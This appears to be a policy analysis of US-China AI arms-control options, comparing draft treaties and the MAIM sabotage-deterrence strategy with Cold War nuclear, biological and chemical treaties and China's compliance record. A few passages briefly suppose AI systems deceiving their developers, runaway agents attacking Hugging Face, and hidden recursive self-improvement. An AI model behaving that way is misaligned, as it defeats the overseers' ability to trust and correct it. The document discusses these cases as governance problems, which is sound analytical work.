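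The draft gives China more than Amodei does. China would have the same formal status as the United States, which would have to stop before it could turn its advantage in compute into a permanent lead. If the coalition's export controls replaced the current American ones, Beijing would help run the kind of system that now restricts it. These terms should appeal to Beijing if it expects to lose the race, but it would have less reason to stop now if it expects to overtake the United States, for example by mastering advanced chipmaking after 2030. Beijing would also have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and bar its scientists from some research.

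The United States would give up more than China, and sooner. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. American companies could keep selling the better models they already had, so their lead would not disappear immediately, but the draft agreement would stop them from renewing it with each new model.

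The argument for accepting this loss is that racing is worse. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and point out that governments regulate nuclear power to avoid far smaller dangers. The draft would be a reasonable exchange if the US and Chinese governments shared that view, but at present neither does, and Trump has rejected much milder limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and suggest introducing the agreement in stages. They also worry that the task will get harder as chips spread and training methods improve.

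### Liu Chong's graded responses

Liu Chong's suggestion could begin within the existing dialogue. If the two countries used the same terms for AI risks and attached a response to each level of danger, officials would know in advance how to respond to an emergency. At a low level, for example, technical staff might exchange information about a new kind of attack. At a higher level they might use the incident channel within an hour, and at the highest both governments might suspend a type of system until they understood what had gone wrong.

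The United States and China could both accept the lower levels without changing who leads in AI, since neither falls behind by reporting a runaway agent. The September agreement has no threshold for warnings, and the lower levels would supply one.

The highest danger levels would be much harder to negotiate. If an American model showed signs of deceiving its developers, China might call this the highest level of danger and demand a suspension, while Washington might blame a faulty test. If only American companies had reached that level of ability, a rule that looked neutral would stop them and leave Chinese companies free to catch up. The United States would probably insist on deciding for itself when to suspend a system, and China would want the same right. But a temporary pause after a specific accident is easier to accept than a permanent ceiling, because each government can expect to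 resume work and the accident would give both evidence of the danger.

### Threatening sabotage instead

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country came close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than trust it. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and think it already describes the position of the major powers.

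The threatened country could act in steps. It might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's power supply or computer networks. Bombing the data centre would be the last resort. Knowing this, the leading country would avoid a sudden bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make the possible responses clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and keep advanced chips and model parameters away from terrorists. It also recommends making the United States less dependent on Taiwan for chips.

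Under MAIM, the country behind never has to agree to stay behind. The country ahead can keep an ordinary lead in products and research, but it can't safely use that lead to make its rival helpless. This fits a low-trust relationship better than any treaty, and China would not have to wait for the United States to relax its export controls.

But deterrence by threat of sabotage works only if each country can recognise a rival's bid for dominance in time. Nuclear deterrence relies on missile launches being easy to detect, whereas recursive self-improvement could take place inside a data centre that looks the same as before. A government that feared noticing too late would have a reason to attack early. The leader could also spread its work across many sites or keep copies of its models, so that sabotage caused only a short delay. If the attack became physical, two nuclear powers would be fighting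 over an estimate of what an AI system might soon be able to do.

Accidents would make these judgements harder. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face entered a Chinese AI laboratory while both countries were threatening to sabotage each other's research, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for the first American strike.

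## Why the United States and the Soviet Union accepted arms limits

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each expected the other to cheat, yet they agreed to limit nuclear tests, missile launchers and missile defences, and in 1987 to abolish a whole class of missile. They rejected many more limits than they accepted. A proposal's chances depended largely on how well each country could monitor the other without exposing its own secrets, and on whether the limit would keep the weaker country behind.

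The table sets out one failure and three successes. The warhead counts include short-range weapons, and the Soviet ones are Western estimates.

| | Warheads, US and Soviet | What it covered | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | 9 and 0 | All dangerous nuclear work | An international authority that owned the plants |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 28,000 and 4,200 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each country's own sensors |
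| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | 26,500 and 14,500 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 23,500 and nearly 40,000 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors, as well as satellites |

### An offer from the only nuclear power

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs on certain conditions. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the idea came from a board of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The board wanted an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over the main nuclear materials and plants, so that control would depend more on ownership than on inspection. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no Security Council member could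 veto.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with the same steps in the opposite order. Moscow wanted to ban bombs first and discuss controls afterwards, so the United States would have to disarm without any way of checking that others had done the same. Under the American plan, Washington would keep its bombs until the controls were working, which meant the Soviet Union would have to stop its research while its rival was still armed.

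Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Moscow shifted its position slightly. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

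Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet Union still kept making offers. A scientific adviser to the French delegation recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that in 1947 the Soviets proposed a plan much like the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the other side rejected. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

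*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. One concludes that Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that a rival will not see such a plan as fair. Another, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), lists seven plans from July 1944 to June 1946 for controlling atomic energy. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe think the shock of the bomb briefly made it respectable to propose ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

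### A test ban without inspectors

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The following June they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and in August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union had been trying since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests. The main obstacle was underground testing, because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites and had lowered its demand to seven visits a year. Moscow, which regarded compulsory visits as spying, offered no more than three. The negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and finished in less than two weeks. Each country could detect the tests it banned from outside the other's territory, for example by collecting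 radioactive dust from the air.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out about 700 more tests and the Soviet Union about 500, in each case more than before the treaty. The crisis gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement, but they chose which tests to ban based on what they could check.

### Why states refuse inspectors

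In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that the need for monitoring is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons, even when both sides would gain. Inspectors who confirm that a factory isn't making banned missiles may also learn how its permitted missiles work, how many there are and how best to attack the site. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The CIA had described it by 1951, in a report warning that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose American secrets.

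Their mathematical model shows how the trade-off can prevent an agreement. In an example with invented numbers, two states are dividing something worth 100. If they race to arm, the first ends up with 50 and the second with 40, and the race wastes the other 10. The second state could also sign a deal and then try to arm in secret. An attempt would use up 1 and have a 10% chance of succeeding before anyone could respond, in which case the second state would get 80. The example leaves out the small discount the model applies to future gains.

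The second state can gain at most 10 more from a deal than from the race, because the race wastes only 10. An attempt to cheat is worth 3 on average, which is a 10% chance of gaining 40, minus the 1 that the attempt uses up. The second state loses the 10 if the attempt succeeds, since that ends the deal, or if the attempt fails and the first state detects it. If the first state detects a failed attempt with probability q, the deal holds when 10 × (0.1 + 0.9q) is at least 3, so q must be at least 22%.

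If satellites can detect cheating that often, the two states don't need inspectors. If they can't, inspectors would raise q, the chance of detecting it, but what they learn might also help the first state in a conflict. If that raised the first state's expected payoff from a conflict from 50 to 58, it would want at least 58 from the deal. The second state would want at least 43, because it could expect that much by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm (10% of 80, plus 90% of 40, minus 1). Their minimum demands add up to 101, but there is only 100 to divide, so they race and waste 10.

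Arms control between the world wars fits this pattern. In 1922 and 1930 the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They never managed to limit aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain feared that they would reveal how few military supplies it had, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

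Iraq shows how dangerous the trade-off can be. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that both hid his weapons programmes and protected him from assassination. He had reason to worry, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. By 1996 he had suspended the programmes. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was still hiding something, and in 2003 the United States invaded. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

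The trade-off also explains why the Soviet Union, which usually opposed inspections, agreed in 1959 to let inspectors visit its bases in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets to lose. The trade-off explains less about the Baruch Plan, because Stalin wanted a bomb whether or not anyone could inspect his laboratories.

### What had changed by 1972

In 1964 the United States proposed that both countries freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing numbers, under extensive inspection. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials didn't want Soviet inspectors in US factories either, partly because the visits might reveal how American warheads were designed to get past defences.

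Eight years later, the two countries signed the SALT I agreements, which contained similar limits but no inspections. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, which the United States accepted because it had more bombers and more warheads. The other was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country 200 interceptors at two sites, a limit they halved in 1974. The treaty was meant to keep both countries vulnerable. If one could stop most of the missiles fired in retaliation, it might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

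Each country relied on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means, to verify compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's. A satellite could photograph a missile silo or a submarine but couldn't count the missiles in storage, so the negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference between 1964 and 1972 to better satellites. In the appendix to their article, they write that the two negotiations were fifteen years apart and that the United States first launched spy satellites in that time. The gap was actually eight years, and the first successful American spy satellite flew in 1960, before either negotiation. Satellites had improved greatly by 1972, but so had the Soviet Union's position in missiles. A freeze in 1964 would have left it far behind, whereas by 1972 it had more land-based missiles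 than the United States. Because both changes happened over the same period, this case can't show which mattered more.

Both governments were still competing when they accepted arms limits. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time in the ABM negotiations. This helps explain why a government that wanted to win the Cold War would sign an arms limitation treaty.

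Both countries then added thousands of warheads by putting several on each missile, which SALT I did not forbid. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. American satellites spotted a banned Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of western Europe. In 1981 the United States proposed that neither country have any missiles of this kind. The Soviet Union refused, because it would have had to give up missiles it had already deployed, while the United States would only have had to cancel a planned deployment. In late 1983 the United States began to deploy its own missiles in Europe, including the Pershing II, which Soviet leaders feared could hit Moscow within minutes.

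Satellites alone could not verify limits on these weapons, because mobile launchers could move at night. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". As a treaty became more likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American plants working on stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections.

The solution was to limit what inspectors could see. Each country stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked just like that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors used an X-ray machine to measure the second stage without opening the container. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which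 told the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. In August 1986, during a discussion of inspecting troops in Europe, the head of the general staff warned the Politburo that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning weak and badly organised divisions. The politicians overruled him because they had decided that secrecy did more to protect the generals from embarrassment than the country from attack. The Soviet Union later offered to let inspectors inside its missile factories, which was more access than Washington wanted.

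In a 2026 book, Vaynman puts more weight on domestic political change. She argues that a new leader or social unrest makes a rival's future behaviour less certain, and that a state which had always expected deception may then risk an agreement with intensive inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 fits this argument well, but it also fits the trade-off theory, since he judged the dangers of inspection differently from the generals.

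By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspections continued until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped taking part in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. New START expired in February 2026.

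### A treaty without any checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or storing germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, and satellites are little help, because a building where people grow anthrax looks much like one where they make vaccines. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

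The United States accepted such weak checks largely because it had given up biological weapons in 1969 and thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The outside world learned the true scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

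In Coe and Vaynman's model, states should never make a deal when cheating is so unlikely to be detected. The superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention anyway, and the Soviet Union cheated, as the model would predict. Even after the cheating was discovered, the United States opposed stronger inspections for the convention in 1991, mainly to protect secrets in its own biodefence research. The Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1992, does have inspectors.

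Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiations, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of violating it, which supports this argument. The biological weapons case supports it less, since the United States publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980 and had no wish to make such weapons again. A five-year delay would be much more serious with AI, because a country that cheated could develop several generations of models in that time.

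### Whether limits had to wait for parity

Fujimoto and Benz write that the United States first tried to preserve its nuclear lead and turned to arms control only after the lead had mostly gone. One of the works in Hatz's review similarly argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other. The authors think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

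The Baruch Plan and the freeze proposed in 1964 support this view. Each would have stopped the Soviet Union while it was behind the United States, and the Soviet Union rejected both.

The Partial Test Ban is the clearest example of a country accepting arms limits without parity. When the Soviet Union signed it in 1963, the United States had more than six times as many warheads, a ratio close to the current US advantage over China in AI compute. The Soviet Union still had enough missiles and bombers to destroy several American cities, so both countries had reason to fear a war. The treaty also left the Soviet Union free to catch up, which it later did.

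Japan is another, less encouraging counterexample. In 1922 it accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. The agreement held for over a decade, but Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. The INF Treaty instead required larger cuts from the side with more missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States.

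A weaker country is therefore more likely to accept a ban on a particular dangerous activity than a limit on the overall size of its forces. The nearest equivalents in AI would be a ban on certain experiments and a cap on total compute. China's leaders would probably see a cap set at today's levels much as Soviet leaders saw the freeze the United States proposed in 1964.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

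Missiles are easier to limit than AI for several reasons. Fujimoto and Benz, citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. They add that AI is digital and advances much faster. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, and the INF Treaty came six years after the first American proposal. AI limits that took that long to negotiate could be out of date before anyone signed them.

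It is also much harder to prove that an AI system no longer exists. INF inspectors watched crews burn, crush or blow up missiles, and replacing one would have required a factory. A company could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few hard drives. Better software can also make a model stronger without any new hardware for inspectors to count. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched xAI's Grok 4 with far less compute.

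Belfield (2024) makes the best case for the comparison in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He argues that training the largest models requires huge, expensive data centres and chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods that governments control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that his argument would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for large concentrations of chips. The Kimi result suggests that better algorithms are already reducing that need, at least for developers who stay a few months behind the frontier.

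The interwar negotiations may be a closer comparison than the nuclear ones. A large data centre resembles a battleship because it is slow to build and hard to hide. Its use is more like aircraft production, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states that want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. Coe and Vaynman mention one solution the interwar powers could have tried, a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have been easy to check but ruinously expensive. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a smaller sacrifice of the same kind, because it bans all large training runs, whatever their purpose.

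Economic incentives also differ between nuclear weapons and AI. By one estimate, the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, in 1996 prices, so an agreement to build fewer could save money. Frontier AI is also expensive to develop, but companies expect to earn the money back from customers, and governments expect economic growth. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both sides gain from a deal by dividing the resources an arms race would waste. If an AI race produces more wealth than it wastes, the case for a limit depends on the catastrophes the limit would prevent, and the two governments don't agree on how likely those are. Hatz's review cites several writers who point out that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to settle the question.

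Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, because nuclear history provides concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious proposals even where its treaties can't serve as models. One work she reviewed found that governments could share simple nuclear safety technology fairly easily, but that more complex technology required close cooperation and trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and recommend starting with confidence-building measures. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they set up their direct line in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles.

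## Which arms-control treaties China has joined and on what terms

China denounced most of the major arms-control treaties before it joined them. Between 1984 and 1997, it accepted international rules on nuclear exports, nuclear tests, and biological and chemical weapons. Foreign inspectors have since made about 700 visits to China under the chemical weapons treaty alone. But China has never agreed to limit the number of its nuclear weapons.

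| Agreement | China's decision | What it asks of China |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Refused | No tests above ground or under water |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Joined in 1984 | Inspections at civilian nuclear plants that China offers |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Joined in 1984 | No biological weapons, but no inspectors |
| Montreal Protocol | Joined in 1991 | An end to chemicals that damage the ozone layer |
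| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Joined in 1992 | No help for other countries that want nuclear weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed in 1993, ratified in 1997 | No chemical weapons, and regular inspections |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Signed in 1996, never ratified | No nuclear tests of any size |
| Three-way talks on nuclear arsenals | Refused | A limit on warheads or missiles |

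### Nuclear rules that China had called unfair

The IAEA checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Sha Zukang, who led many of China's disarmament negotiations in the 1990s, says in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that China once saw the agency as a "watchdog" for rich countries. China joined in 1984, when it was preparing to build nuclear power stations, and Sha recalls that the IAEA helped the new industry meet technical standards.

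China joined on lenient terms. Because it already had nuclear weapons, it could choose which civilian plants to open to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has visited only a few of them. China can also end such voluntary measures at any time. It stopped giving the IAEA yearly figures for its civilian plutonium after 2017, shortly before its arsenal began to grow quickly.

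The NPT recognises five nuclear powers, those that had tested a bomb before 1967, and bars every other member from having nuclear weapons. China qualified because it held its first test in 1964, but it called the treaty discriminatory for more than twenty years. Sha adds the objection that other countries had written the NPT before Beijing took China's seat at the United Nations in 1971.

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*. Sha says the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow had convinced Beijing that disarmament was making progress and that a big country should show that it was willing to help. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, put more weight on China's isolation after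 the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France had also announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only nuclear power outside the treaty. Joining required little of China, since it kept its weapons and could build more.

Three years later the members had to decide whether to extend the NPT permanently or for a fixed period. By Sha's account, he arrived in New York to find that his government had decided at the last minute to support only 25 years. He says he persuaded it to reverse the decision by pointing out that nearly 100 countries, already a majority, had sponsored a permanent extension, and that many of them were poor countries on good terms with China. With a 25-year limit, he argued, other governments would also know when they could start building bombs. Sha gives himself the central role and gets some dates wrong, including the year China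 joined the NPT. But one argument he calls "very powerful", that China should not oppose the developing world, came up again in the test-ban negotiations.

China's compliance has been better where its promises were precise. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold ring magnets, a part used in enriching uranium, to a Pakistani plant that the IAEA could not inspect. The United States threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to help any such plant again. Gill and Medeiros report that the Clinton administration believed China had kept that promise. In October 1997 China promised in writing not to start new nuclear projects with Iran, and it cancelled a plant there that would have prepared uranium for enrichment.

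China's promises about missiles were looser, and Chinese companies took advantage of them. In the early 1990s China agreed to follow the main guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports, in exchange for the US lifting sanctions, but it did not accept the group's detailed list of parts and materials. China seems never to have delivered its larger M-9 and M-11 missiles to Iran, but its companies sold guidance parts and manufacturing equipment that Iran could use to build its own. Similarly, American officials believed that China had halted the sale of two reactors to Iran, while Beijing called it "suspended".

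### The test ban

China gave up more when it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Gill and Medeiros describe this as the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to verifiable limits on its own weapons capabilities. China had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the treaty made permanent a large American advantage in test data.

China rejected the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union offered in 1963, because signing would have delayed or prevented its bomb. It called the treaty, which banned above-ground nuclear tests, a fraud, and carried out its own first test above ground a year later.

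By 1996 China was under much greater pressure to stop nuclear testing. After France's last test that January, China was the only one of the five nuclear powers still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about the risk of pollution from the Chinese test site, and most developing countries wanted a ban. Japan froze its grants to China but not its far larger loans, so the financial penalty was small.

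Chinese officials disagreed over whether to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The army and the weapons laboratories said China was "not technically ready" to stop testing. The foreign ministry argued that refusing would damage China's image as a responsible power, and that a ban would also hold back the United States and Russia. The leadership sided with the ministry. Zou Yunhua, an army officer on the negotiating team, gives similar reasons in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* and says China suspended its tests partly to reassure others that it would sign on time.

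But China also took care to finish its testing first. It carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, more than twice its usual rate. Its diplomats held up the talks by demanding an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for mining or digging canals. In June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections. It may have needed further tests less than foreigners thought. The Chinese government said in 1999 that it had learned to make small warheads by the 1980s, and a committee of the US Congress accused it of stealing American designs. China probably signed because of outside pressure, and was able to do so in 1996 because of its laboratories' progress.

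China also obtained stricter conditions for inspections because it feared other countries would use them to spy. An inspection for a suspected secret test needs 30 votes on a 51-member council. *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises* (Filarowski, 1998) describes how American and Chinese specialists later practised such inspections together.

No real inspection has taken place under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty because it is not in force. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including China and the United States, ratify it, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In March 1999, President Jiang Zemin promised to send the treaty to China's legislature "very soon", the Acronym Institute reported. The US Senate rejected it that October, and neither country has ratified it since.

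The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway and includes about a dozen facilities in China. It has recorded no Chinese nuclear test since 1996. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly conducting a small nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it, and the treaty organisation said its sensors had detected nothing that matched a nuclear test. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could have missed a smaller one. An on-site inspection might have settled the dispute.

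### What chemical weapons inspectors see

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best test of whether China will tolerate foreign inspectors. It suited China better than the NPT because it bans the weapons for everyone. It also requires Japan to destroy the shells and canisters its army abandoned in China in 1945, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says have turned up in more than 120 places. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out, a serious concern for China, which has a large chemical industry.

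The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. A routine visit to a factory works like this:

1. Each year the government declares which plants make or use chemicals that could go into weapons.
2. The OPCW chooses a plant and gives notice, usually 48 hours for the more dangerous chemicals and five days for the rest.
3. Inspectors from other countries tour the plant with government escorts, compare its records and equipment with the declaration, and may take samples.
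4. They leave after a day, or up to four days at the more sensitive plants, and report any discrepancies.

In 2015 China had about a quarter of all industrial sites declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to a government report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. But it had received only about a tenth of the 3,000 industry inspections that Diplomat Magazine (2015) counted worldwide, probably mainly because a rule limits each country to 20 inspections a year at less sensitive plants. In 2016 China received exactly 20 of these, along with eight at more sensitive plants and 11 connected with Japan's abandoned chemical weapons.

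By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to official figures in China Daily. No other member had received more than 500 industrial inspections. Most of the rest concerned the Japanese weapons. The OPCW (2024) counted 168 such visits by September of that year, and said Japan's programme had destroyed more than 105,000 of the 127,000 items declared. At destruction sites inspectors watch the work, install recording equipment and check documents (OPCW, 2017). China had good reason to welcome these visits, since they confirmed that Japan, a former enemy, was destroying its weapons.

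The 508 factory visits are better evidence. Chinese officials have let foreign inspectors into commercial plants about 18 times a year for more than 25 years, including during several crises with the United States. They accepted the visits because the inspectors worked for an international body, the same rules applied to every member, and the inspections had a narrow purpose.

These visits do not show that China would open a military laboratory at short notice, which the convention can also require. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The country under inspection can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it can't simply refuse. No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how Beijing would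 respond.

China says every inspection has confirmed its compliance, and NTI's *China Chemical Overview* also records this claim. But the US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify that China is complying with the convention, because of Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. Routine factory visits probably would not settle that question, since the research takes place elsewhere.

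### Money for the ozone layer

China took a similar path with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China stayed out at first. Rich countries had released most of the CFCs in the air, while Chinese factories were just beginning to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people.

In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in London to set up a fund that would pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. Rich and poor countries had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the fund, and developing countries had ten more years to comply with the protocol. China joined a year later. It has since received over a billion dollars from the fund, more than any other country. It ended nearly all its legal CFC production in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline.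 The protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them another incentive to join.

Then some companies cheated. In 2018 American government scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have been, which meant somebody was again making the chemical, once common in insulating foam. Investigators from a British campaign group visited Chinese foam factories, where managers admitted using it because it was cheaper. In 2019 an international team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large share of the new emissions, about 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

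Chinese inspectors found only a few illegal producers, far too few to explain the emissions, but the government tightened its checks and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level. There is no sign that Beijing ordered or approved the production. The case is still a warning about any agreement that depends on China policing its own companies, since nobody noticed the production for years. It also shows the value of measurements that need no Chinese permission, because sensors in two neighbouring countries detected emissions from production that China's own inspectors had missed.

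### Three-way nuclear talks

China has consistently refused to discuss limits on its arsenal with the United States and Russia. In the early 1980s it said it would consider talks once the two superpowers had halved theirs. Gill and Medeiros note that by 1988 it wanted "drastic" cuts first. Both countries have cut their arsenals by more than three-quarters since then, but China still has not joined talks.

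American officials can therefore say that China keeps demanding more before it will join, and Beijing can answer that the gap between the arsenals is still enormous. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. In 2020 a Chinese official said that China would gladly join the talks if the Americans reduced their arsenal to its level, but he knew they would not.

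The University of Maryland's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) credited China with more restraint than many Americans recognised. China had kept a small nuclear arsenal for decades and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. That case is weaker now, because the arsenal has roughly doubled since 2019, and staying out of arms-control talks lets China keep expanding it.

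When the New START limits on American and Russian weapons expired in February 2026, China's foreign ministry expressed regret but said China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026) reports that Trump had not answered a Russian offer to keep the limits for another year. In May, Xi and Putin blamed Washington for letting the treaty lapse. They also said that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, threatened stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). China has good reason to worry about missile defences, because even a shield that could never stop thousands of Russian warheads might stop the few Chinese warheads that survived an attack.

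Beijing's position moved slightly in November. Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on the 19th and declared that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). China had turned down three-way talks for years, and two days before the meeting EconoTimes' *Trump to Discuss Nuclear Arms Reduction at Shenzhen Summit With Xi, Putin* (2026) reported that China saw no fair basis for them.

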